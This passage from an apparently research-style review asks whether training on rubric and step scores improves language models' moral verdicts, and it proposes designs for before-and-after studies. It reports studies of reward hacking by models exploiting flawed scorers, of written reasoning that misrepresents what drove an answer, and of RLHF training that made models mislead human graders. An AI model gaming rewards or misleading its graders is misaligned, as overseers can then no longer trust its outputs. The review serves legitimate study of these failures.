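p / (p + (1 − p) × α)

With p = 0.3 and α = 0.5, the success rate approaches 0.3/0.65, or 46 per cent, as the developer samples more solutions. If the scorer instead rejected every wrong solution and half of the right ones, the success rate would approach 100 per cent.

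Agrawal and colleagues retrained the Qwen scorer to rank a correct next step above a tempting wrong one. The retrained scorer accepted 47.1 per cent of wrong steps and rejected 12.7 per cent of correct ones, up from 4.3 per cent before retraining. A small model trained with the new scorer got 42.5 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 31.2 per cent for one trained with the old scorer, but it did slightly worse on two harder sets. The paper doesn't report scores for the untrained model, so it is unclear whether either scorer improved it.

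### Where step scores helped

The best evidence for step scores comes from the experiments in which Gadetsky and colleagues saw models collapse, because the researchers also trained each model on answer checks. This table averages their results on three sets of math problems.

| Model | Answer checks | Human-labelled step scores | Unsupervised step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8%* | 47.3% |
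| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | collapsed too early to test | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | collapsed too early to test | 48.6%* |

\* Measured on the last saved version before reward hacking began.

Step scores matched or beat answer checks wherever there was a usable model to test. The two starred figures depend on stopping training in time, which was feasible because a sudden drop in reply length made the collapse obvious. A slow decline in quality would be much harder to notice. The training problems were far easier than AIME problems, so the models could presumably solve a fair share of them from the start. That may explain why step scores helped here and not in the experiments by Tiwari and colleagues, though the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

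Answer checks also miss errors. Zhang and colleagues had people read solutions with correct final answers, and a substantial share contained wrong steps, especially on harder problems. A developer who selects or trains on the final answer rewards those solutions in full. Most step scorers often miss these errors too. On average, the two scorers that Zhang and colleagues built found them 54 and 58 per cent of the time, while nine other open scorers found them only 4 to 38 per cent of the time.

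The researchers suspect that the usual way of testing scorers is partly to blame. Developers tend to prefer the scorer that most often picks a solution with the right answer, but a scorer does worse on that test if it correctly marks down solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps. In their comparison, a scorer trained on human labels was much better at locating errors than one trained on labels derived from final answers (56.5 against 40.1 out of 100), but one percentage point worse at picking right answers. Several popular scorers gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40 per cent of solutions, which suggests they had mostly learned to judge the answer.

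### From proofs to moral arguments

Step scores suit mathematics well because a complete solution with no wrong steps has a correct answer. A perfect scorer that also required a finished solution would therefore leave a model nothing to exploit. The failures described above all come from scorers that made mistakes or accepted unfinished work, and better scorers should reduce both kinds of failure.

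A moral argument can pass all the checks and still reach a bad verdict, as Answer A did in the hidden-diagnosis case. A step scorer would have to mark the argument's weighing step as correct or wrong, which is the judgement the developer hoped to avoid.

Labels would also be harder to get for moral reasoning. The cheap labeling method, which finishes a solution several times, needs a known right answer. The same difficulty arises for AI systems that act over many steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action by such a system was correct. Developers of these systems estimate an action's value from the eventual outcome, but a hard moral case has no agreed outcome to use in this way.

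The minimum rule fits moral arguments badly, though it suits proofs, where one wrong step usually breaks the whole proof. Suppose an adviser gives three reasons for telling the patient her diagnosis: she has a right to know, she will need to trust her doctors, and informed patients always live longer. The last claim is false, but the other two may be enough to support the verdict. The minimum rule would still give the whole argument a low score. A sum would take off only a few points, even if the verdict rested on the false claim. To choose the right deduction, a grader would again have to weigh how much each reason contributes to the conclusion.

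## Does the same thing happen in moral reasoning?

Zhang and colleagues trained two open models on the moral rubrics of *MoReBench* and nearly doubled the rubric score of one of them. But they did not measure whether its verdicts got better or worse, so their study can't show whether the effects found in medicine and mathematics also occur in moral reasoning. The other evidence is less direct. Some studies compare the reasons and verdicts of models not known to have been trained on moral rubrics, and others train models on reasons and verdicts together.

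### Lofty language from ordinary models

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas. One was the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to save his dying wife by stealing a drug he can't afford. Others included the trolley problem and a case in which a doctor must decide whether to tell a patient the truth.

Language models then sorted the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which differ in what a person's reasons appeal to.

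| Stage | What the reasons appeal to | Models' answers | Typical human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | Rules and laws | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | Abstract principles, such as rights | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | Universal ethics | 31% | about 5% |

The top two stages account for 86 per cent of the models' answers but only about 20 per cent of people's. Even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. The average was 5.20 when the researchers asked only for an answer and 5.61 when they asked the model to respond as a moral philosopher, but the differences between prompts were not statistically significant.

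Developers usually train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Kasat and colleagues suggest that raters reward appeals to rights and universal principles, so models pick up the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning behind it, which they call "moral ventriloquism". This is plausible, but they did not compare any model before and after such training, and they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. As a partial control, they offer a model tuned for programming, which used a sparser moral vocabulary but had a higher average stage than GPT-4o (5.33 versus 5.22).

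The stages also can't show whether a model is really reasoning from principles, because a model that was would score 5 or 6 as well. The result is more useful as a warning that if nearly every answer already appeals to rights and principles, a criterion that rewards such appeals will mostly separate answers by length.

### Reasons that do not fit the choice

Kasat and colleagues also compared the stage of the reasons in each answer with the chosen action. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two classifications are unrelated and 1 when one fully predicts the other. They found a fairly strong link, with a V of 0.61. If there were only two kinds of reasons and two kinds of actions, all equally common, a V of 0.61 would mean that reasons and actions matched about 80 per cent of the time.

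Some models, however, showed decoupling, giving reasons from Stages 5 and 6 for actions that the researchers considered more typical of Stages 3 and 4. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large models trained for reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B. A judge that scored only the quality of the reasons would miss this mismatch.

Much of this decoupling may not be real, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and a person at any stage can argue for or against stealing the drug. The study's charts code each action as breaking or following a rule and treat rule-breaking as the principled choice. In the doctor's case, nearly all the models followed the rule, presumably by advising the doctor to tell the truth. "The patient has a right to know" is a high-stage reason for that advice, but this coding would count the two as mismatched. Answer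 B in the hidden-diagnosis case would look decoupled for the same reason.

The models also made the same choice in most of the dilemmas, which leaves little to compare. Nearly all of them broke the rule in three of the six and followed it in the doctor's case, so only the Heinz and lifeboat dilemmas produced much disagreement. All six are famous cases or close to them, and the models were probably trained on many discussions of them.

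Some of the published figures also conflict. One caption gives the distance between each model's mix of stages and the human mix as 0.20 to 0.76, while another puts every model above 0.60. The main table has 10 per cent of answers at Stage 4, but a chart shows Stage 4 answers from only two of the 13 models, at about 11 per cent each, which would be less than 2 per cent overall. The top two stages dominate in both the table and the chart, but claims about particular models are hard to rely on.

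Kasat and colleagues go further and argue that the models hardly respond to the dilemma, since the average stage varied by only 0.33 between dilemmas. But the models' actions varied a great deal. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) found that the value preferences of nine models shifted significantly as dilemmas became more complex. The models seem to use the same elevated language across dilemmas while making different choices.

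### Switching between moral theories

If a rubric rewards consistent reasoning, it matters whether consistency goes with better verdicts. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason through 1,200 scenarios in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five moral theories according to how much the step drew on each. A step might get 40 points for duties, 30 for consequences and 30 for character.

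The leading theory changed from one step to the next 55 to 58 per cent of the time, and only about one argument in six kept the same leading theory throughout. Some of this switching may be noise, because the leading theory at each step averaged only 24 to 29 points. An even split would give each theory 20, so a small change in the scoring could change the leader.

The scenarios came from three older benchmarks that label a correct answer for each case, so the researchers could measure accuracy. Arguments that kept the same leading theory throughout reached the labelled answer 63.8 per cent of the time, compared with 61.8 per cent for those that switched at every step. Consistent arguments were 6.7 points more accurate for GPT-5 but 2.2 points less accurate for Llama. Consistency is therefore a weak guide to whether a verdict is correct, even in cases with an agreed answer.

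A smaller experiment tested the effect of enforcing consistency. Six OpenAI models answered 100 scenarios. They answered either freely or in four set steps, using either one assigned moral theory or any mix of theories. The table gives their average accuracy.

| | Any mix of theories | One assigned theory |
|---|---|---|
| Four set steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free-form answer | 53.8% | 54.0% |

The set steps improved accuracy by 7 points, but only when the models could combine theories. A developer who rewarded strict application of one theory might therefore get tidier arguments but less accurate verdicts. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers changed the models' instructions rather than training them. The results for an assigned theory also average over all five theories, including some that may suit everyday cases poorly.

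Huang and colleagues combined several measures of switching between moral theories into a single consistency score. The score had a correlation of 0.96 with a language model's ratings of coherence. But the model had seen which theory led each step and was instructed to give high ratings for staying with one theory. Human readers, who did not see these labels, gave consistent and inconsistent arguments the same average rating, about 81 out of 100. Huang and colleagues note that their rating form may have been too coarse to detect a difference. Even so, a developer who relied on the correlation with the model's ratings would think the score measured something readers value, which the human ratings don't support.

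### Whether the written reasons drive the verdict

Training on written arguments can improve verdicts only if the arguments, or whatever produces them, affect the verdicts. Kasat and colleagues review earlier evidence that they often do not. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent what caused its answer. For example, a model might pick an option because of its place in a list and then explain the choice by the option's merits. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 routinely leave out what influenced their answers.

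The evidence on moral reasoning is more mixed. *MoReBench* found that models usually changed their choice when their reasoning was replaced with essays for the opposite side. This shows that models will follow an argument they are given, but not that their own arguments determine their choices in normal use.

Huang and colleagues looked for signs of moral theories inside two open language models, Llama and Qwen. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to predict from each language model's internal activity how much each reasoning step drew on each theory. The probe's error was 22 per cent lower for Llama and 17 per cent lower for Qwen than the error from guessing based only on the step's position. So the theories in the text correspond to something in the models' internal activity, though a probe can't show that the models use this information to reach their verdicts.

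They then altered the internal activity while the models wrote. Before this, consistent arguments were slightly more accurate than inconsistent ones in both models. The intervention widened the gap from 2.8 to 4.0 points in Qwen but removed it in Llama, where it went from 1.3 points to −0.2. Only the altered models ran in a compressed form, so compression could explain part of the change.

The verdicts themselves were easy to change. The researchers challenged each of 40 finished arguments in three ways, such as by citing an authority. The models reported changing their judgement, at least in part, in 88 per cent of trials when the original argument had switched between theories and in 68 per cent when it had not. This difference is less certain than it looks, because the paper's significance test treats all 120 trials as independent even though each argument appears in three of them.

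### Training on the *MoReBench* rubrics

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether moral questions, which often have several acceptable answers, need a training method that preserves variety. They compared methods including GRPO and DAPO, which push a model towards the highest-scoring answers, and FlowRL, which tries to make the frequency of each answer reflect its score. They did not set out to test whether rubric training improves moral judgement.

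Using GPT-5 as the judge throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to imitate GPT-5's decisions. It agreed with GPT-5 87.07 per cent of the time on *MoReBench*'s public dilemmas, but only 69.21 per cent of the time on the Theory set, where a model has to reason within a named moral theory. In the medical experiments, the weak judge agreed with stronger models about as often as this judge agreed with GPT-5 on the public dilemmas, but still gave more and more undeserved credit as training went on.

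The reward was the share of positive weight earned minus the share of negative weight incurred:

r(x, y) = Σ₊ wᵢjᵢ / Σ₊ wᵢ − Σ₋ |wᵢ|jᵢ / Σ₋ |wᵢ|

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and jᵢ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. The first fraction covers the positive criteria, and the second covers the negative ones, which an answer meets by making an error. The reward therefore runs from −1 to 1.

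Each fraction has its own denominator, so errors lower this score much more than they lower the ordinary *MoReBench* score. The climbing rubric has 45 points of positive weight and 6 of negative weight. The answer that recommends leaving the sick climber behind kept 94 per cent of the marks under the ordinary score, but here it would get 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. An answer would have to miss half of the positive weight to lose as much through omissions.

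This improves on a plain sum, but the penalty for an error depends on how many other errors the expert happened to list. If leaving the climber behind were the only error in the rubric, the same answer would get 0, and if it were one of four equally weighted errors, the answer would get 0.75. The reward also doesn't penalize errors that nobody listed. In the hidden-diagnosis case, Answer A would get 1.0 despite its badly weighed advice to conceal, and Answer B would get 0.7.

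The table shows the average score of a single answer before and after training.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, public | Llama 3.1 8B, public | Qwen2.5-7B, Theory | Llama 3.1 8B, Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
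| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

DAPO did best in every column, so preserving variety brought no advantage on this measure. The higher scores are harder to interpret because the paper leaves out two important details.

The paper does not say which model graded the final answers. It describes GPT-5 as the benchmark's judge and the small model as the judge for training, and either could have produced these scores. If the small model did, the table shows only that training raised the reward it was designed to raise. The scores on the Theory set would be especially doubtful, since the small model disagreed with GPT-5 there almost a third of the time.

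The paper also does not report whether the researchers kept the test cases out of training. If they did not, a model could have learned which points the experts wanted in those particular dilemmas and scored well on them without reasoning any better about new ones.

The final scores are also unremarkable for a small model. Gemma 3 4B, about half the size of these models, scored 69.7 per cent on the public dilemmas when Zhu and Lazar tested it. If its answers avoided every listed error, its score would be about 0.66 under Zhang and colleagues' formula, almost the same as Qwen's after DAPO training. Training may only have taught two older models to write the kind of thorough answer that newer ones already write.

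Even with an independent judge and new test cases, the study would show only that answers met more of the experts' criteria. Zhang and colleagues report no separate measure of whether the models recommended better actions, and no ratings by people who read the answers without the rubrics. The recommendations could therefore have improved, worsened or stayed the same.

### One template and one compromise

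The published answers to one dilemma hint at what the training rewarded. In it, a brand sends a fashion blogger an unreleased dress and offers her career opportunities in return for a positive review. The dress is poor, and the question is whether she should praise it or expose its flaws.

Zhang and colleagues show two answers from each of three training methods. All six describe the situation, list the pros and cons of both options, and recommend much the same compromise, which is that the blogger should publish an honest but constructive or balanced review and contact the brand privately. This includes both answers from FlowRL, the method meant to preserve variety.

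The same pattern appeared on a larger scale when Zhang and colleagues mapped 500 high-scoring answers to each of several questions, placing answers with similar meanings close together. In the six cases they show, answers to mathematics problems formed several clusters, while answers to moral dilemmas formed one. They conclude that good moral answers tend to follow a limited number of ethically appropriate approaches, which would explain why a method that concentrates on one kind of answer works so well.

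Another explanation is that the reward favours a template. Listing pros and cons for each option efficiently meets many criteria that check whether an answer mentions something. Proposing a compromise also helps, because it shows concern for both the readers and the brand. If this is right, the answers look alike because the template scores well, and a well-argued case for refusing any deal with the brand would score lower because it says less about the other side. Zhang and colleagues partly concede this when they describe the six answers as "apparent multi-perspective consideration without substantive diversity" under the current reward.

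The evidence isn't enough to choose between these explanations. The compromise is sensible advice that many thoughtful people would give without training on rubrics. The paper shows no answers from before training, so the models may already have been giving this advice. The rubrics also don't force a single verdict, since *MoReBench* gave nearly equal scores to expert essays arguing for opposite conclusions.

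The map may also be misleading. Two solutions to a mathematics problem can use quite different terms, but two answers about the blogger will both mention reviews, readers and the brand, whatever they recommend. Adding the experts' opposing essays to the map would be a simple check. If they landed in the same cluster, the clusters would reflect an answer's topic more than its verdict. Counting how often each model recommended each action before and after training would be even more informative.

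### Training on reasons and verdicts together

The best evidence that training on moral reasoning can improve verdicts comes from *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025), which also trained models on the verdicts. The study first tested how different instructions affected the accuracy of 12 open models on four sets of moral questions with labelled answers. Asking for reasons before the answer raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Asking the model to reason within a particular system of values and an ethical theory raised it by 3.7 points, so specifying these added almost nothing. Asking it to reason from first principles raised accuracy by 7.3 points.

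They then had two large models write out their reasoning and answers, filtered these for quality, and trained a model with three billion parameters to imitate the ones that remained. The training also rewarded the small model when its reasoning meant the same as the large model's. Its accuracy rose on all three sets of test questions, and it rose most when the reasoning started from first principles.

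Training on written moral reasoning clearly did not harm the verdicts here. But every training example ended with the large model's answer, so the small model could have improved mainly by copying those answers rather than learning from the reasoning. These questions also have labels, unlike the hard cases for which developers want component scores. A developer who has labels has less need to score the reasoning.

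Verdicts can also get worse after moral training. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* reports that reinforcement learning with moral rewards lowered a 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgements, by about 11 points. The paper does not attribute the loss to rewards for reasoning in particular.

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) tried to train a model to follow one moral theory, such as utilitarianism, in cases it had not seen. Their reward scored the verdict and the language of the argument separately. Claude Sonnet 4 first worked through 680 ambiguous dilemmas under each of three theories and labelled the action each theory supports. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model then earned 3 points for choosing the labelled action, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each keyword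 associated with the theory, up to 2 points.

An and Du argue that this design cannot produce a model that uses the right words but makes the wrong choice. The arithmetic supports them when a group of answers includes both right and wrong choices. A wrong choice with the maximum number of keywords gets a reward of −1 + 2 = 1, while a right choice with none gets 3. But GRPO compares answers only within a group, which here had four answers. Suppose all four make the right choice and contain 0, 2, 4 and 6 keywords. Their rewards are 3.0, 3.6, 4.2 and 4.8, so their advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. Once a model reliably makes the right choice, training therefore rewards only the vocabulary.

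An and Du tested the model on 50 dilemmas they had kept out of training. They scored how closely its choices matched each theory's labels, then converted the scores into shares that add up to 1.

| Theory trained | Share before training | Best share during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology (duties and rules) | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 (no improvement) |

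The conversion exaggerates differences. At one possible setting, a model that matched the three theories' labels 80, 42 and 38 per cent of the time would get shares of 0.964, 0.022 and 0.014. An and Du also report each model's best result during training, measured on the test dilemmas themselves, which makes the gains look larger than they might on a fresh test. The deontological model's results peaked halfway through training and then declined.

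Even so, the utilitarian result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can change a model's verdicts in new cases when the reward includes the verdict. It is much weaker evidence about component scores, because An and Du report no run that rewarded only the keywords. Such a run would show whether changing the language of an argument also changes its conclusion.

The study also measured verdicts only by whether they matched a theory's label. In one of the dilemmas, a soldier finds a wounded enemy who can't fight now but will soon be able to. The utilitarian label is to kill him, which the laws of war forbid. A model would score higher for choosing to kill him if it were trained on the utilitarian labels, and for refusing if it were trained on the deontological ones.

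## How can one tell whether moral judgement itself has changed?

Zhang and colleagues raised two models' scores on moral rubrics without checking whether the models gave better advice afterwards. To find out, researchers would have to measure both the component score and the quality of the verdicts before and after training, judging the verdicts by a method not used in training. The warning signs used in medicine, the exploitation rate and the self-internalization gap, can't replace this judgement of the verdicts because neither measures what an answer recommends.

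### A before-and-after study

The researchers start with one model and hold back two sets of cases from its training. One set has rubrics for measuring the component score, and the other tests verdicts. They train a copy of the model on component scores from other cases, then test it on both sets. As in the medical experiments, a judge that played no part in training should mark the held-out rubrics.

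Testing several saved versions of the model would help, because verdicts could improve early in training and get worse later, as the gold scores did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A single test at the end would miss this. But the researchers should decide in advance which version counts as the main result, since picking the worst one afterwards would exaggerate any decline.

Researchers also need a control, because long training on almost anything can change a model's verdicts. They could train a second copy of the model for the same number of steps on the same cases, with the component scores shuffled at random among the answers to each question. They could reward a third copy for length alone, to show how much of any change comes from writing more. The copies may change by different amounts even with equal training time, so the researchers should also report each copy's KL divergence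 from the starting model.

The nearest existing example is *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where certain biases came from. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the version tuned as a chatbot strongly favoured inaction and the answer "no". The untuned version did not, and neither did Centaur, which its developers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. Centaur's result suggests that the biases don't come from fine-tuning in general. But chatbot tuning changes many things at once, so the comparison can't show what training on component scores would do.

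### Finding out what the model recommends

Researchers can't grade a model's moral verdict until they know what it is, and this can be hard to establish. Cheung and colleagues found that rewording a question could reverse a model's advice. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people's answers to opposite wordings differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the gap for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" also affected the answers. If training made a model more likely to answer "no", researchers using a yes-or-no test could mistake this for a change in its moral views.

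Asking each question in both directions helps but isn't enough. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten recent models on 20 dilemmas, varying the wording, the order of the options and their labels separately. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost perfectly balanced when the question was reversed, but it had the strongest preference of any model for an affirmative verdict, whatever word or label expressed it.

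Huang addresses this by letting the model state its decision in free text and having a second model record which action the first one chose. Recording models from two different families agreed on 99.3 per cent of the decisions that both scored. Agreement could be this high because they only had to identify the recommended action, not judge whether it was right.

### Cases on which experts agree

The most direct way to measure a model's verdicts is to test it on cases with an agreed answer. Several experts judge each case independently, and the researchers keep the cases on which nearly all the experts agree. A model that starts to get these cases wrong has probably got worse. But a strong model may already get nearly all of them right, which leaves little room to detect an improvement. The experts may also share a bias.

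The cases also need to be new and to include irrelevant facts. Kilov and colleagues took the 12 cases in their first experiment from published collections, and they warn that models may have seen these in training. Published cases also tend to include only the facts that matter, so the writer has already separated the morally relevant facts from the rest. For their second experiment, they wrote 12 new cases that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones, and several models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant facts.

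Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coefficient on this skill was +0.14 in the first experiment and −0.35 in the second, according to *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by MINT, a research lab that studies ethics and AI. In the statistical model that Kilov and colleagues used, these figures mean that raters would prefer Claude's answer to the human one about 53 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 41 per cent in the second.

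Suppose researchers have 400 agreed cases, and a model gives a good verdict on 320 of them before training. Training on other cases raises its component score on held-out rubrics from 0.60 to 0.80. Its verdicts on the 400 cases change as follows.

| | Good after | Bad after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good before | 280 | 40 | 320 |
| Bad before | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 304 | 96 | 400 |

The share of good verdicts falls from 80 to 76 per cent, a net change of −4 points, while the component score rises by a third. To see whether chance could explain the fall, the researchers can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the 64 verdicts that changed. If training had no overall effect in either direction, about half of those would have improved and half would have got worse. The test statistic is:

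(40 − 24)² / (40 + 24) = 256 / 64 = 4.0

The corresponding p-value is about 0.046, only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. This means that chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large in fewer than one study in 20. An exact version of the test gives about 0.06, just above the threshold. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the net change runs from −7.9 to −0.1 points.

This would be moderate evidence that the model's verdicts on agreed cases got worse while its component score improved, but it would not show that the component score was responsible. The control copy, trained on shuffled scores, might end with 318 good verdicts, getting 40 cases right that the trained model gets wrong and 26 cases wrong that the trained model gets right. The same test would then give 14²/66, or about 3.0, with a p-value of about 0.085. The researchers would have some reason to suspect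 the component score, but they could not rule out chance.

The test also treats the trained model as fixed, but training the same model again with different random choices could produce different mistakes. The researchers would need several training runs to generalise about the method. A fall on agreed cases also might not carry over to the disputed cases that component scores are meant for.

With 100 cases and the same proportions, 10 verdicts would get worse and 6 would improve. The statistic would be 16/16 = 1.0, with a p-value of about 0.32, and the researchers might wrongly report that training had not harmed the verdicts. If the true rates of change were 10 and 6 per cent, a study with 100 cases would detect the decline about 17 per cent of the time, and one with 400 cases about half the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it would take almost 800 cases. *MoReBench*'s test of opposing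 essays used 30 cases.

### Grading with and without the argument

For cases without an agreed answer, researchers can ask people to grade the model's verdicts. To keep the model's argument from swaying the graders, researchers can show them only the case and the recommended action. In the hidden-diagnosis case, graders would see "conceal the diagnosis" from Answer A, without its citation of the consent rule or its orderly premises. But this also hides good arguments, some of which might have shown a grader a consideration she had missed. Graders who see only the action may just report the opinions they already had.

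Another approach is to show graders two whole answers, one from before training and one from after, and ask which gives better advice. They have no rubric and don't know which model wrote which answer. It is also better not to tell them that a model wrote either, since *A moral Turing test* reports that people's beliefs about the source of a moral judgement affect how much they agree with it. This comparison can pick up good qualities that no rubric lists, but a well-written argument can make a bad verdict look better.

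There is good evidence that training can raise human approval of a model's answers without improving them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 paper by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, found this in models that are now old. After a model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people with three to ten minutes to check each answer approved of its answers more often, although it was no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18.3 points on programming problems. Wen and colleagues could detect this because both tasks had right answers to check against.

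Graders have even less to check in moral advice. Landes, Francis and Everett found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both. Graders of moral answers also often disagree. In Kilov and colleagues' first experiment, an average of 72.4 per cent of raters chose the more popular answer in each comparison. This is better than chance, but with about 12 raters per comparison, random choices would put a little over 60 per cent in the majority.

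Researchers could learn more by showing whole answers to one group of graders and only the recommended actions to another. Suppose that training raises approval from 70 to 80 per cent in the first group but leaves it at 70 per cent in the second. The training has then made the model more persuasive, but there is no sign that it recommends better actions. If approval rises in both groups, the model's recommendations have probably changed in a way that people favour.

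### Changing details that should not matter

Researchers can also test a model without deciding which verdict is right, by changing a morally irrelevant detail and checking whether the verdict changes. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, unrelated stories before moral questions. The stories were pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (such as getting ready for work) or unpleasant (such as a foul smell). They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from a duty.

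In their main test, a model chose between an action that followed a common moral rule and one that broke it. Shaw and colleagues read off the probability that the model gave to each action and calculated:

p(follows the rule) / (p(follows the rule) + p(breaks the rule))

The most striking result was that unpleasant stories lowered this figure for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, by more than 30 percentage points on average in easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. But stories of every kind lowered it for that model. Compared with neutral stories, the largest average drop was a little over 10 points, so much of the effect seems to come from adding any unrelated text. The other open models were also small. GPT-4.1, the only large model, showed no significant effect when it judged other people's behaviour.

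Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made two of them more sensitive to it. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect in easy cases but didn't remove it, which is some reason to hope that training on reasoning could make verdicts steadier. However, in one published example, Qwen3-4B was asked which action to choose and instead used an irrelevant story about an untidy roommate to predict what the user was likely to do.

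Cheung and colleagues tested a different detail, whether an option requires someone to act. Their first study compared four models with 285 people on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and more often than people did. In the group problems, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant carrying on as before. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, again found that the models favoured inaction, including in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

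Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, object that 13 dilemmas are too few to compare models reliably, and built a set of 218 paired cases. In one pair, a friend is ready to kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, he will act only if you ask him to, and in the second, he will act unless you stop him. A model that answers "no" to both "Will you have him do it?" and "Will you stop him?" lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second. Lee and colleagues call two "no" answers omission bias and two "yes" answers action bias. The table shows four of their eight models.

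| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

Gemini-2.0-Flash had the lowest omission bias of the eight models, but it was less consistent than Llama-3.1-70B because it often acted in both versions. So if training reduced a model's omission bias, researchers would have to check that it had not just made the model more likely to act. Lee and colleagues found that asking models to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias and increased consistency, though in some cases it also made them more likely to act. Training on component scores might have the same effects.

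The consistency of a model's verdicts doesn't show whether they are good. A model that always advised doctors to conceal bad news would be perfectly consistent and give terrible advice. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the general point in their title, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

### Changing facts that should matter

A model's verdicts may be stable only because it ignores the details of the case. Researchers can test for this by changing a fact that ought to affect the verdict. Suppose the patient in the hidden-diagnosis case has told her doctor that she doesn't want to know her test results. Most people would think this matters a great deal, and a model that still advised the doctor to tell her everything would need a very good reason. If training made a model less likely to change its advice in such cases, the model might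 be learning to produce a standard answer for each topic.

MINT's overview describes a study of 20 models that responded too little to consequences and too much to wording. The models preferred truth to loyalty in 93.48 per cent of cases and kept to their preferences even when told that the consequences would be bad. But they gave the same verdict on only 60 to 80 per cent of reworded versions of the same dilemma.

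Deciding which details are relevant requires some moral judgement. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that adding an emotional state to a situation reversed up to 20 per cent of yes-or-no moral judgements, even though the action stayed the same. Some of those reversals might be reasonable if the emotion suggested something relevant, such as remorse or spite. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) added vivid descriptions of suffering that someone could relieve by breaking a rule. One reader could dismiss these as emotional colouring, while another could take them as evidence that the suffering was severe. Experts should therefore classify each change as relevant or irrelevant before anyone tests the model. The model would then pass a pair of edits only if its verdict changed with the relevant fact and stayed the same with the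 irrelevant one.

### Choices in tasks where the model acts

A model may give good advice and still act badly when it has a task to finish. Shaw and colleagues cite earlier work that found a gap between the values models state and those their actions imply. To measure this gap, researchers could give the model a simulated job before and after training and record what it does. *LLMs as Machini Moralis* reports a study of this kind, which fine-tuned models to behave either as purely self-interested agents or as agents that also ask what would happen if everyone did the same. The study then examined how the models set prices in competitive markets and handled dilemmas involving self-driving cars.

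A model's actions are a useful check on its graded arguments because they are harder to improve with eloquence. But actions can change even when moral judgement has not. A model might stop charging unfair prices because it has become more honest, but also because training has made it worse at finding profitable prices or because it recognises that the job is a simulation. Researchers should therefore also measure ordinary competence at the task.

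### Without moral truth, what counts as worse?

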